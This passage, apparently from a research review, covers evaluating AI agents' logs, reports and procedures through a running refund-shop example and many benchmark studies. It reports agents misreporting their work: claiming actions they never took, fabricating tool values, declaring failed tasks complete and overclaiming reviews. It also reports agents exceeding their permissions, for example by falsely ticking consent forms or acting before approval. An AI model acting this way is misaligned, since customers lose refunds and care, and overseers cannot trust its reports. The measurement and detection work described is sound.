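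Personal data is a harder problem because the most useful fields are often the most sensitive. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal information and that tool arguments and results may be sensitive. The earlier version of its agent conventions left system instructions and input messages out of traces unless the user turned them on. A trace of the kettle refund with the default settings could therefore contain the payment but not the shop's policy or the customer's "yes".

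Removing personal data can also destroy evidence. If the kettle shop deletes all card numbers from its logs, nobody can check whether the refund went to the original card. The shop could instead replace each number with a code that stays the same throughout the run. An evaluator could then check whether the payment and refund used the same card without seeing any card numbers.

Benchmark creators and model developers may also withhold logs because they fear exposing trade secrets, or worry that published solutions will end up in training data and spoil the benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues recommend anonymising logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access to them. Kapoor and colleagues went further and shared all their agent logs. This was easier for them than it would be for a shop, since tasks in benchmarks such as τ-bench use invented customers. Controlled access is a reasonable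 compromise for real cases, although outsiders must trust the evaluators' account of what the logs contain.

Some companies also have a legal duty to keep logs. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this date to no later than December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An ordinary refund agent would probably fall outside the high-risk category. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 does not explicitly require a record of steps that the system should have taken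 but didn't.

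## Do agents report truthfully what they did?

An omission does the most harm when the agent says it took the step. If an agent writes "your refund is on its way" without issuing the refund, the customer will wait instead of asking again, as they would if they had heard nothing, and the shop gets no complaint to alert it. The table lists four errors that can make an agent's account differ from what happened.

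| Error | Example from the kettle shop | Evidence that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming an action it never executed | The agent says it emailed a notice but made no such call. | list of executed calls |
| Stating data that no tool returned | The order lookup returns nothing, and the agent says the kettle cost $60. | tool results |
| Declaring a failed task complete | The payment service rejects the refund, and the agent writes "You're all set." | final state |
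| Calling a tool that doesn't exist, or giving invalid details | The agent calls `refund_order`, which the shop doesn't have, or makes up an order number. | tool list and stored records |

The last error is a false assumption inside a tool call, but it leads to a false statement if the agent ignores the error message that follows. None of the four errors implies that the agent meant to deceive.

### Claimed actions without a call

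Cao and colleagues found that in τ-bench's airline tasks, GPT-5 repeatedly promised to take an action the user had confirmed, then did not make the tool call. In the kettle shop, the customer would confirm the refund, read "I'll refund your $60 now", and never get the money.

A false claim can also lead to real actions. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked a "Pay" button and reported a message confirming the payment, although no such message appeared in the tool output. The agent then created calendar events from reservation details it had never seen.

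The harness sometimes contributes to false reports. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tests 13 mostly older models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The share of runs in which the agent reported a tool's result without executing any call ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. The proprietary models executed no tool call in 469 runs. In 462 of these, the model wrote a call and a final answer in the same output, and the harness accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the call. Qwen2.5-14B made calls in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% when it used its native call format. The rates may therefore not carry over to another harness.

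Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested newer models, most of them in their makers' own command-line products. The agents had to review every file in a collection, for example to audit the security of a billing service. Software counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to it reached the agent. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review. It didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%, and admitted the review was incomplete in only 19.6%.

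The models differed in how they misled the reader. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 59.0% of its incomplete runs, but it was never simply silent about the gap. Grok-4.6 made false claims in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs but said nothing about the gap in 65.9%. A check limited to explicit claims would therefore make Grok-4.6 look far more honest than it was.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed 58.2% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. The researchers suspect that training rewards convincing reports, but they did not test this. They made the collections demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so the rates probably overstate the problem in easier work.

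### Data that no tool returned

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model responds when a tool returns nothing usable. Its 1,024 items cover 16 domains, including banking and flights. Each item asks for an exact value, such as an account balance, that only a tool can supply. The model had to call the tool, which always failed in one of eight ways. The main analysis covers the 688 items in which the tool was supposed to return the requested value.

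A response counted as dishonest if it presented an unsupported value without a warning or gave a false reason for withholding one, such as "I am not able to access account balances" when the tool offered exactly that. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a prompt telling it to base its answer on the returned value, was dishonest in 14.1% of cases. Nearly all of these were unsupported values. The rate depended heavily on what the tool returned:

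| Tool result | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Error status (server error or timeout) | 0% |
| Success status, but the response is cut off | 3.5% |
| Success status, but no data | 8.1% |
| Success status, but the requested field is missing | 14.0% |
| Success status, but the value is outdated or unavailable | 18.6% |
| Success status, but the value is unreadable | 23.3% |
| Success status, but the value reads "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |

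These rates count an agent as fabricating whether it makes up a balance, such as $4,182.30, or reports "the balance is #Zx!!" after receiving that string. Both responses fail the customer, but the made-up balance is far more likely to deceive.

The fabrication rate also depended on the prompt. It was 10.2% without the instruction about tool results and 24.7% with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, though the CrewAI test replayed a single turn instead of running the full loop. Three other models also fabricated more often with the instruction than without it, by 6 to 17 percentage points.

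Requiring the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer cut the main rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. This safeguard is easy to add, but every tool result in the test was unusable, so a company would need to check separately that the extra line doesn't make the agent reject good data.

### Failed tasks declared complete

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed runs from τ²-Bench by models from eight families. In one run, an airline agent announced a $686 refund that was not in the database. Advani counted a failed run as a "false success" if its closing message used phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" and did not admit failure. False successes made up 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures. The rate by model ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. A manual check of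 100 such labels confirmed 92, although an agent that refunded the wrong item could use the same phrases in an honest report.

The rate of false claims was only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the customer also has tools and can see whether a repair worked. Advani suggests that this independent check discourages false claims, but telecom was the only domain with this design, so other differences between the domains could explain the result.

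More recent agents make the same error when they control robots. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents 30 simulated tasks, such as inserting a graphics card, and let them decide when they had finished. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed episodes, and Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, did so in 70.9%. Each agent claimed completion in more than 90% of all its episodes, so the claim was weak evidence of success. Claude Code had succeeded in 74% of the episodes it declared complete, compared with about 70% of its episodes overall.

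The agents often had evidence that their claims were false. In an analysis of 23 of the tasks, a fresh model that saw only the final camera frames the agent had already received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, this judge was the same underlying model without the history of the episode. The agents made most of their false claims without looking at the scene again (69.7% for Claude Code and 92.1% for Codex). A separate check of the evidence before the agent reports therefore seems worthwhile, although these detection rates do not measure how often the judge would reject a real success.

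Checking individual actions helped less. When software told the agent which grasps and placements had failed, the share of failed episodes in which it claimed to have completed the task fell from 87.5% (14 of 16) to 81.2% (13 of 16). This is a difference of one episode, and each condition had only 60 episodes.

*CodeActionBench* (2026), another robot benchmark, reports lower rates. Three agent configurations wrongly claimed success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts. Its agents could run out of budget before making any claim, which lowers these rates without making the agents more honest, so testers should count such runs separately.

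An agent can also announce success before it knows the result. In a test in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026), the agent booked a step by writing a line in its reply, and software refused bookings that broke the task's rules. The agent normally learned of a refusal only on the next turn, and Qwen3.6-35B presented 70 of 86 refused bookings as completed work. When a notice of the refusal appeared in the same turn, it did so for none of 89. The kettle shop could avoid this by holding back the agent's closing message until the refund tool has returned its result.

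### Calls with invented names or details

Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, looked for calls that could not work because the agent had assumed something false about its environment. They confirmed 9,595 of these "hallucinated" calls among 120,801 calls in 4,398 coding-agent runs, or about 8%. Missing files and folders accounted for 43%, missing Python modules or names for 42%, and calls that did not match the tool's schema for 13%. Failed runs made up 81% of the sample and contained more such calls, so the rate in ordinary use may be lower. Some of these calls may also have been sensible exploration.

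Shan and colleagues traced recovery in 1,606 cases. Agents that recovered needed a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens. In 30.3% of the cases, the agent never retried the call.

Software can catch many of these errors before the call runs. StateMirror, a detector by Shan and colleagues, compares each call's assumptions with the files and tools that exist. On 2,508 labelled calls, 94% of its warnings were correct and, judging by its scores, it caught about 72% of the hallucinated calls.

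A similar detector in the kettle shop would reject an order number that doesn't exist but accept one that belongs to another customer. Gurram tested the effect of such mistakes by replacing one argument in an agent's first call with a valid but wrong value, such as another patient's identifier. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong outcomes rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. It was rare for an agent to notice the problem and repeat the call correctly. To catch these errors, the shop would have to compare the order number with the customer's message or the result of an earlier lookup.

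### Matching claims to executed calls

To check a report, an evaluator splits it into separate claims, looks for an executed call that matches each one, and reads that call's result. The evaluator flags a claim if it has no matching call or if the call failed. Suppose the kettle agent ends with "I confirmed that your kettle is eligible, refunded $60 to your card and emailed you a notice."

| Claim | Executed call | Result | Verdict |
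|---|---|---|---|
| confirmed eligibility | none | – | flag: no call |
| refunded $60 to the card | `issue_refund`, $60, original card | succeeded | supported |
| emailed a notice | `send_notice` | error | flag: call failed |

The test is reversed for claims of not acting. "I haven't changed your address" is supported if no call changed it.

Code can check the precise claims. Gurram's validator compares dates, prices and other values in the agent's answer with the correct tool results, and it compares claims about writes with the resulting state. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the tools signs a receipt for every call. If the agent says a search found five results and the receipt records three, the claim fails the check. Receipts that the agent never refers to reveal unreported calls.

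This method finds an omission only if the agent claims to have taken the missing step. If the kettle agent had written only "I refunded $60 to your card", the method would not have flagged the missing eligibility check. Agents normally leave individual steps out of their reports. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) found that agents' final reports from 5,851 real coding sessions mentioned about one action in eleven.

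Vague wording also makes reports hard to check. An agent that says "You're all set" names no action, and one that says "All tests pass" gives an outcome without saying how it established it. In one of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, an agent said that all tests passed after only searching the test files. When their matching rules could not classify a claim, they asked a language model whether the log supported it. On a sample of 99 such claims, the model accepted 67%, while a human coder accepted 36%.

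Advani found a similar weakness in five LLM judges that read whole runs. The best setup scored 0.64 at telling false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as true. Smyth and colleagues made the task easier by using code to establish which files the agent had touched, so the judge only had to interpret what the report claimed about them.

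A claim that the log supports can later become false when an action has delayed effects. While a refund is still "processing", the log supports "I've requested your refund" but not "the money is in your account". A promise such as "I'll email you shortly" has no matching tool call at first, so evaluators should leave it pending until the email is due.

A tool may also report success when it has changed nothing or returned bad data. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, lists empty results, cut-off data, outdated copies and minor error codes that an agent can mistake for success. If `issue_refund` returns "ok" but the payment service has no refund, the agent's claim that it issued the refund matches the call and its result but is false. The evaluator should then record both that the agent's evidence supported the claim and that the claim was false. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) proposes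 comparing each tool result with the expected outcome and attaching a warning if they differ. The warning would make a silent failure visible to the agent, and Sethi and colleagues' model reported visible failures honestly.

Gaps in the records can leave a claim undecided. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) works through a case in which an email gateway shows four external emails from an agent's account but the agent's log contains only three. Until another record shows who sent the fourth, the verdict on that email is "undecidable".

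## How often do correct results hide a faulty procedure?

Researchers have found that between 0% and 96% of agents' successful runs broke a rule, depending on the model and the test. These runs are false passes, meaning that they pass the outcome check but fail the process check, as when the kettle agent pays the right refund without checking eligibility or asking the customer. Much of the variation comes from differences in what each study counts as a breach.

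### Adding six conditions to success

Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. They kept the benchmark's own scoring of the result and had an LLM judge decide whether each run also met six conditions. Four of these compare policy, tool results, messages and actions to check that the agent followed the rules (policy compliance), stated the rules correctly, stated the data correctly, and made the calls it claimed. The other two check that it respected the customer's stated wishes and that it answered every direct question or explained why not.

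Each condition counts as 1 or 0, and the gated score multiplies all six with the benchmark's verdict:

gated success = success × c₁ × c₂ × c₃ × c₄ × c₅ × c₆

A single failed condition therefore turns a success into a failure.

| Model and tasks | Success | Gated success | Successes that failed a condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% |
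| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% |

In the retail tasks, Mistral beat Kimi on plain success but fell well behind it once the gate's six conditions counted.

Ranking the models by omitted actions gives a different order again. GPT-5 and Mistral each missed 0.23 reference actions per run in retail, and 0.30 and 0.28 respectively in the airline tasks. Kimi missed the most, with 0.67 in retail and 0.70 in the airline tasks, yet it had fewer false passes than Mistral. One likely reason is that missing a reference action often makes the result wrong too, so the run counts as an ordinary failure.

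Many of these false passes involve no skipped step. Cao and colleagues read all 131 of them in the airline tasks and listed a policy compliance error in only 50. Most of the other errors were false statements about rules or data. In one run, GPT-5 looked up a customer who claimed to be a Gold member, and the tool returned "regular". The agent then transferred her to a human colleague and described her as a Gold member in the handover note. The database hadn't changed, so the run got full marks, but the colleague might well have paid her compensation she wasn't due.

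Other cases are closer to the kettle example. Mistral asked a customer to confirm a cabin upgrade for $69, which was the wrong amount. He agreed, and it charged his gift card $209. In another run, a customer wanted to cancel a flight from Philadelphia to LaGuardia. Kimi looked up three of his five reservations, mistook one of them for that trip and transferred him to a human without opening the right one. The correct outcome was to cancel nothing, so this run passed as well.

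### Rules taken from regulations

In *CXBENCH*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for false passes in legally regulated work. Their benchmark has 120 customer-service tasks, 20 each in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits.

In one task, a customer asks a bank to dispute a transaction. Under US Regulation E, a bank may require customers who report an error orally to confirm it in writing, but it must tell them so and give them the address when they make the report. Two agents can file identical disputes even if only one gave this notice, and a check of the bank's records would pass both.

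To detect the difference, Yu and colleagues wrote 53 rule cards. Each card connects a legal obligation to something a grader can look for in the log. For the bank dispute, the card amounts to this:

| Part of the card | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | Regulation E, 12 CFR § 1005.11(b)(2) |
| When it applies | the customer reports the error orally, and the bank requires written confirmation |
| Required step | tell the customer about the requirement and give the address |
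| Evidence | a message in the recorded conversation |
| Test | the message comes before the agent asks the customer to confirm the draft dispute |

The test in the last row is the benchmark's own. An agent that gave the address just after the customer confirmed the draft would fail it, though it might well satisfy the regulation. So Yu and colleagues don't conclude from a false pass that someone broke the law.

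Coded rules cover matters such as the order of events and the agent's permissions, and an LLM judge uses a checklist for points that require reading the conversation. A run passes the process check only if it satisfies every coded rule and every checklist item.

Seven models attempted each task once, which gave 840 runs. Of these, 582 (69.29%) passed the outcome check, but only 116 (13.81%) passed both checks. The other 466 runs that passed the outcome check, or 80.07%, were false passes. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each passed the outcome check in 77.5% of their runs, but GLM-5.1 passed both checks in 21.67% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 13.33%. GPT-4o mini passed the outcome check in 75 runs and both checks in three.

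The gap was widest in banking, where agents got the outcome right most often. They did so in 94.29% of runs but passed both checks in 5.71%. In telecommunications, the figures were 67.14% and 26.43%.

Missing confirmations can't explain these results, because in the benchmark's standard setting the agent only prepares a draft, and the harness submits it after the simulated customer has confirmed the details. The agents mostly got the notices, checks and wording around that step wrong. For example, GPT-5.4 mini sent an insurer a request for a total-loss review with all the right details, but never checked whether the person reporting the loss had the authority to do so. It also gave the required notices for its first draft, but didn't properly carry them over when it corrected the draft. The missing authority check could let a stranger act on someone's policy, while the fault with the notices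 looks more like untidy paperwork, but either one would have failed the run.

### What the rates depend on

A long list of conditions produces many false passes even when an agent rarely breaks any one of them. If an agent meets each of six conditions in 95% of its successful runs, and the breaches are independent, it meets all six in 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of those runs. GPT-5's retail results are similar. It met each of Cao and colleagues' six conditions in 83–99% of its runs, and all six in 73% of its successful runs.

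Both studies also treat every breach as disqualifying. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting breaches by risk. The judge in CXBench labels each finding critical, major or minor, but even a minor finding fails the run. This strict scoring suits a bank that wants to know how many cases contain anything to correct, but it is less useful for estimating how many customers an agent has harmed.

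The measured rate of false passes also depends on how breaches are detected. In CXBench, the LLM judge alone rejected 329 of the 466 false passes, coded rules alone rejected 38, and both rejected 99. If only the coded rules counted, 137 of the 582 successes would be false passes, which is 24% instead of 80%. The breaches that only the judge found may be just as real, since code can't tell whether a sentence amounts to a misleading promise, but including them makes the 80% figure only as reliable as the judge.

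Some of the rules don't come from the law. One coded rule requires an insurance agent to read the policy summary before checking the reporter's authority. Yu and colleagues took it from a company's workflow, and the regulations they cite don't prescribe that order. Agents broke this rule in 47 of the false passes. Dropping it would raise Qwen3.6-Plus from 18 full passes to 24. Dropping any other single rule would barely change the better models' results, because most failing runs also fail for another reason.

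A comparison in which GPT-5.4 could submit its drafts itself shows most clearly that scoring matters. Its outcome rate rose slightly, from 64.17% to 67.50%, but the share of runs that passed both checks fell from 20.83% to 0.83%, or one run in 120. Yu and colleagues had kept a rule that forbade agents to submit anything, although the new setting required them to submit. When they rescored the same runs without the checks specific to submission, 18.33% passed.

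The corrected figure is fairer, but it may be too generous to the agent. Nine runs passed when Yu and colleagues removed only the ban on submitting. The other 13 passed only after the researchers also dropped checks such as whether the customer confirmed before the agent submitted. A company would want to keep that check, and in some of those 13 runs the agent may have submitted without the customer's confirmation.

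### Results from newer models

Neither experiment included the strongest models of late 2026. Several later benchmarks test models closer to that level, and most of them grade with code instead of an LLM judge.

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) contains 47 simulated cases built from the records of real patient advocates, who help people obtain care. For example, the agent might have to find out which insurer pays for a walker, get a prescription and place the order. Software checks each action when the agent takes it, including whether the agent had permission, whether it had evidence for what it claimed, and whether the action was forbidden. Fourteen models made three attempts at each case. Of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome, 254 (28%) broke at least one rule.

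Claude Opus 5, the most successful model, reached the outcome in 81.6% of its runs, but 36% of those successes broke a rule. GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in 53.9% of its runs, and only 14% of those successes broke a rule. The share of successes that broke a rule also rose with difficulty, from 11% in the easiest group of cases to 45% in the hardest.

Runs that reached the correct result but broke a rule took longer than clean successes, averaging 80 steps against 56. When Vasudevan and colleagues compared runs by the same model on the same case, the run that broke a rule was shorter in only a third of the pairs. In Elkoussy and Perez's artificial workflows, by contrast, larger models reached correct answers without making the required calls. They suspect that models answer from memory when following the procedure takes a lot of work. The pattern may differ because an agent can't recall a patient's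 consent from memory.

A model that acted without a required permission in one attempt at a case usually did so again in another. In one case, a patient wanted a mobility scooter, and agents put a false authorisation on the same consent form in all 16 successful runs. In the run that Vasudevan and colleagues print, Claude Opus 5 ticked a box confirming that the patient had reviewed how to revoke his consent, without ever asking him. The form itself mentioned the revocation terms, so this requirement was at least visible. That counts against one possible explanation for such uniform failure, which is that the benchmark hides the requirement too well by showing agents general guidance on consent but not the permission rules for the case.

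Other studies found far fewer false passes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks and looked only for writes that the user had not authorised. These occurred in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. The rate was 4.1% without the 45 ambiguous tasks, in which the agent often acted when it should have asked.

*BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest rates of rule-breaking in successful runs by strong models. Its 50 tasks come from the workflows of a payments company, and code checks whether the agent had the required approvals, kept within limits and left protected records alone. Claude Opus 5 reached the goal in 32 of its 50 runs and broke no rules in those 32. GPT-6 Sol reached it in 97 of 150 runs and broke a rule in five of those 97. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B broke a rule in 14 of its 63 successful runs. The result for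 Claude is encouraging, but with only 32 successes, the true rate could still be as high as about 9%.

| Study | What counts as a breach | Successes with a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | any of six conditions, including false statements | 27–78% |
| Yu and colleagues | any coded rule or checklist item | 80% |
| Yu and colleagues, code only | any coded rule | 24% |
| Vasudevan and colleagues | no permission, no evidence or a forbidden action | 28% |
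| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | an unauthorised write | 13%, or 4% without ambiguous tasks |
| Zhao and colleagues | a missing approval, a broken limit or a forbidden side effect | 0% (Claude Opus 5), 5% (GPT-6 Sol), 22% (Qwen3.8-27B) |

Claude Opus 5 has both the 0% and the 36% rates, so better models don't fully explain the low rates at the bottom. The tests also have different requirements. Zhao and colleagues' simulated software rejects at least some unapproved actions, and their checks don't cover what the agent tells the customer. In the patient-advocacy cases, nothing stops an agent from sending someone's records to a clinic without asking.

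*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested even newer models. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each committed a violation in 22–24% of the runs they answered, such as telling a customer about a change that the software had refused. These figures cover failed runs as well as successful ones, so they aren't false-pass rates. Each task also contains something designed to tempt the agent into misconduct, so ordinary work should produce fewer violations. But the results suggest that the problem persists in stronger models.

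### Is a good result enough?

False passes matter less to people who think only results count. Kirgis and colleagues describe this objection, which holds that an agent has shown it is capable even if it succeeds in a way nobody foresaw, and that a separate test can check for costly actions.

The objection is strongest when a procedure contains steps that a particular case doesn't need. *MANTRA*'s checks, for instance, required an agent to look up two items after it had learned that the order could no longer change. *One Step at a Time* (2026) uses a more lenient rule, which counts a run as following the procedure if the agent calls at least half of the expected tools. This avoids failing correct runs when a procedure has branches, but it also passes the kettle shop's shortcut run, in which the agent made four of the five expected calls.

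There may also be a better route than the expected one. An example is GPT-5's unfinished $186 booking for the customer whose ticket it could not cancel or change. The airline's policy allowed a new booking, and the agent had followed the booking procedure. If it had completed the booking, the benchmark would have failed the run, because the reference solution left the database unchanged. This is a fair complaint about narrow references, but it applies to outcome checks too, since an outcome check would have failed this agent for reaching a good result that the evaluator had not foreseen.

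A process check does not have to require a particular sequence of calls. Zhao and colleagues test whether approval came before payment and whether the balance stayed above its limit, and they accept any sequence that meets these conditions. They also ran alternative valid solutions through the grader to confirm that it accepted them.

A calculation illustrates Kirgis and colleagues' reply that a benchmark has to predict behaviour in use. Suppose the kettle agent always pays without checking eligibility. If 5% of the test customers are owed nothing, it passes 95% of the outcome checks. If real customers learn that it always pays, and 30% of those who apply are owed nothing, its error rate rises from 5% to 30%. The change doesn't affect an agent that checks eligibility.

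Kirgis and colleagues offer some evidence that similar scores can hide differences in behavior. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo were about equally reliable on τ-bench's airline tasks, but when the simulated customer pressed for an exception to the rules, GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini. These lapses ended in an improper refund, credit or upgrade, which an outcome check can detect. The example therefore shows that an average score on one mix of tasks predicts poorly for another mix, but not that evaluators always have to inspect the procedure.

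Whether a skipped step matters depends on what the step is for. Some steps, such as a second look at the order or a particular sequence of lookups, only help the agent reach the right result. For these steps, people who judge agents by results are right, and a skipped step is at most a clue when something else goes wrong. *AGIBenchmark* makes a similar distinction. It applies no process check to the five of its 24 task families that set no process constraint.

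A safeguard such as the eligibility check affects the result only in the cases it is meant to catch. A tester who scores only results can expose an agent that skips the check by including enough ineligible orders in the test. But this works only for exceptions the tester thinks of, and each one needs its own test cases. A process check can find the omission in a single run with an eligible order.

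Other steps are owed to a person, such as getting the customer's confirmation or a patient's consent, or sending the bank's notice. Checking the final state can't show whether the agent skipped them, whatever test cases are used. The final state can also hide a breach of a limit that must hold throughout a run. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, an account holds $60 and must never fall below $20. An agent that pays out all $60 has broken the limit, even if a refund restores the balance an hour later. Defenders of process checks are right about steps and limits like these.

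Blocked attempts are harder to classify. In eight of the 14 successful runs in which Qwen3.8-27B broke a rule, the agent tried to act before it had approval, but the software rejected the attempt and no money moved. A company whose own payment system has the same block can reasonably count those runs as successes, but without the block, the same call would have sent the money.

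## How is reliability measured apart from answer quality?

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain that this definition is hard to apply to AI agents in general because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, what requests an agent will receive, or what conditions it will work under. The definition is easier to apply to a single business process. The kettle shop can list its six steps, estimate from past orders how many customers ask for refunds they aren't owed, and specify which tools its agent may call. It can then measure how reliably the agent follows the procedure, separately from the quality of its replies.

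### Separate scores for the same runs

The shop first writes down when each step is due and what evidence would show that the agent took it. It then assembles test cases, including eligible kettles, orders outside the 30-day window and customers who change their minds. Every run of a case starts with the same database, tools, policy, model version and instructions for the simulated customer. The agent attempts each case several times, because a single run can't show whether it handles the case correctly every time or only half the time.

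Each run gets separate grades for its answer, outcome and process. Whoever grades the process should not see the answer's grade, since a person or model who knows that the answer got full marks may read the log less critically. LLM judges are especially prone to this because, as Advani found, they tend to believe confident closing messages. The shop could also hide the closing message from the process grader, because none of the six steps depends on it.

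Suppose 100 refund runs give these invented results:

| | Followed the procedure | Broke the procedure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Poor answer | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The agent gave a good answer in 80% of runs, followed the procedure in 65%, and did both in 50%. It therefore followed the procedure in 62.5% (50/80) of the runs with a good answer, so a manager who read only the good replies could not tell that more than a third of them came from a faulty process.

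The shop has to report separately that 50% of runs had a good answer and were compliant, because the two totals don't determine that figure. With 80 good answers and 65 compliant runs, anywhere from 45 to 65 runs could be both. Averaging the totals into one score of 72.5% would lose even more information.

Adherence was higher among the poor answers (15/20, or 75%), but with only 20 poor answers, a gap of this size could easily be chance. It is therefore weak evidence that the agent writes better replies when it adheres less. Adding the outcome grade would split each of the four cells in two and let the shop also count its false passes.

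### Succeeding every time

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure whether an agent succeeds repeatedly. It is the chance that all of k independent runs of the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. If a task has n runs and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is therefore the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded.

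If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four runs contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. Raising the success rate of 6/8 to the fourth power would give about 0.32, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average because a lucky set of runs raises the result by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds:

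pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

For the same eight runs, pass@4 is 1, because only two runs failed and any group of four must include a success. This measure suits programming tasks where tests can identify a working attempt. It doesn't suit tasks such as issuing refunds, because a customer whose money went to the wrong card can't choose the result of another run.

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly on measures of reliability. For example, agent A might have a 75% chance of success on every case, while agent B always succeeds on three quarters of the cases and always fails on the rest.

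| Chance of success | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| In one run | 75% | 75% |
| In all four runs of one case (pass^4) | 32% | 75% |
| In at least one of four runs of one case (pass@4) | 99.6% | 75% |
| In one run each of four randomly chosen cases | 32% | 32% |

Agent B is easier to work with because the shop can identify the cases the agent fails and send them to a person. Rabanser and colleagues make the same argument for measuring consistency. But the last row shows that pass^4 is not the chance that the next four customers all get correct service, because those customers will usually bring different cases.

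Real agents fall between A and B. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of runs on Yao and colleagues' retail tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so it must have succeeded at some tasks almost every time and at others rarely.

Pass^k depends on what the grader counts as success. If the kettle agent skips the eligibility check in every run, and the customer happens to be owed the full $60, its pass^8 can be 1 for the outcome and 0 for the process. The shop should calculate pass^k separately for each. Faulty tasks also lower pass^k, because a task that no agent can pass counts as zero for every k.

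### Repeated runs in a simulated bank

Success can fall quickly over repeated runs on the banking tasks in the τ-bench family. Sierra's τ-Knowledge test, which introduced them, includes 97 tasks and a knowledge base of 698 documents. A task requires 9.5 tool calls on average and up to 33, and the agent has to find some of the tools by reading the documents.

| Model and access to documents | One run (pass^1) | All four runs (pass^4) |
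|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, searching files with shell commands | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.2, searching by meaning | 24.7% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, searching files with shell commands | 20.6% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, given the required documents | 39.7% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.5, choosing among search methods | 37.4% | 20.6% |

The first four rows are from the March 2026 launch, and Sierra had added the GPT-5.5 result by May. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores reflect early 2026.

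The setup with the best score on one run was not the most reliable at launch. GPT-5.2 did slightly better on one run with shell commands, but it succeeded in all four runs more often when it searched by meaning (13 of the 97 tasks, or 13.4%, compared with nine, or 9.3%). The difference is small enough that chance could explain it.

Sierra reports that pass^4 more than doubled between the launch and GPT-5.5, from 9.3% to 20.6%. The 9.3% comes from the launch setup that scored best on a single run. The most reliable setup at launch reached 13.4%, and measured from there, pass^4 rose by only about half. Some of the gain may also come from the search tools rather than the model, because the later test offered a choice of keyword search, search by meaning and a shell.

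Some failures were procedural errors. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending. The agent has to work out the right order itself, and many agents followed the order in which the customer had asked. In another task, a customer falsely says the bank has approved all her disputes, and many agents applied the credits without checking. Sierra attributes about 5% of failures to ordering mistakes and 4% to trusting false claims like this one. These errors lowered the outcome score because the task designers had built cases where such errors change the database.

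### Rates for single steps

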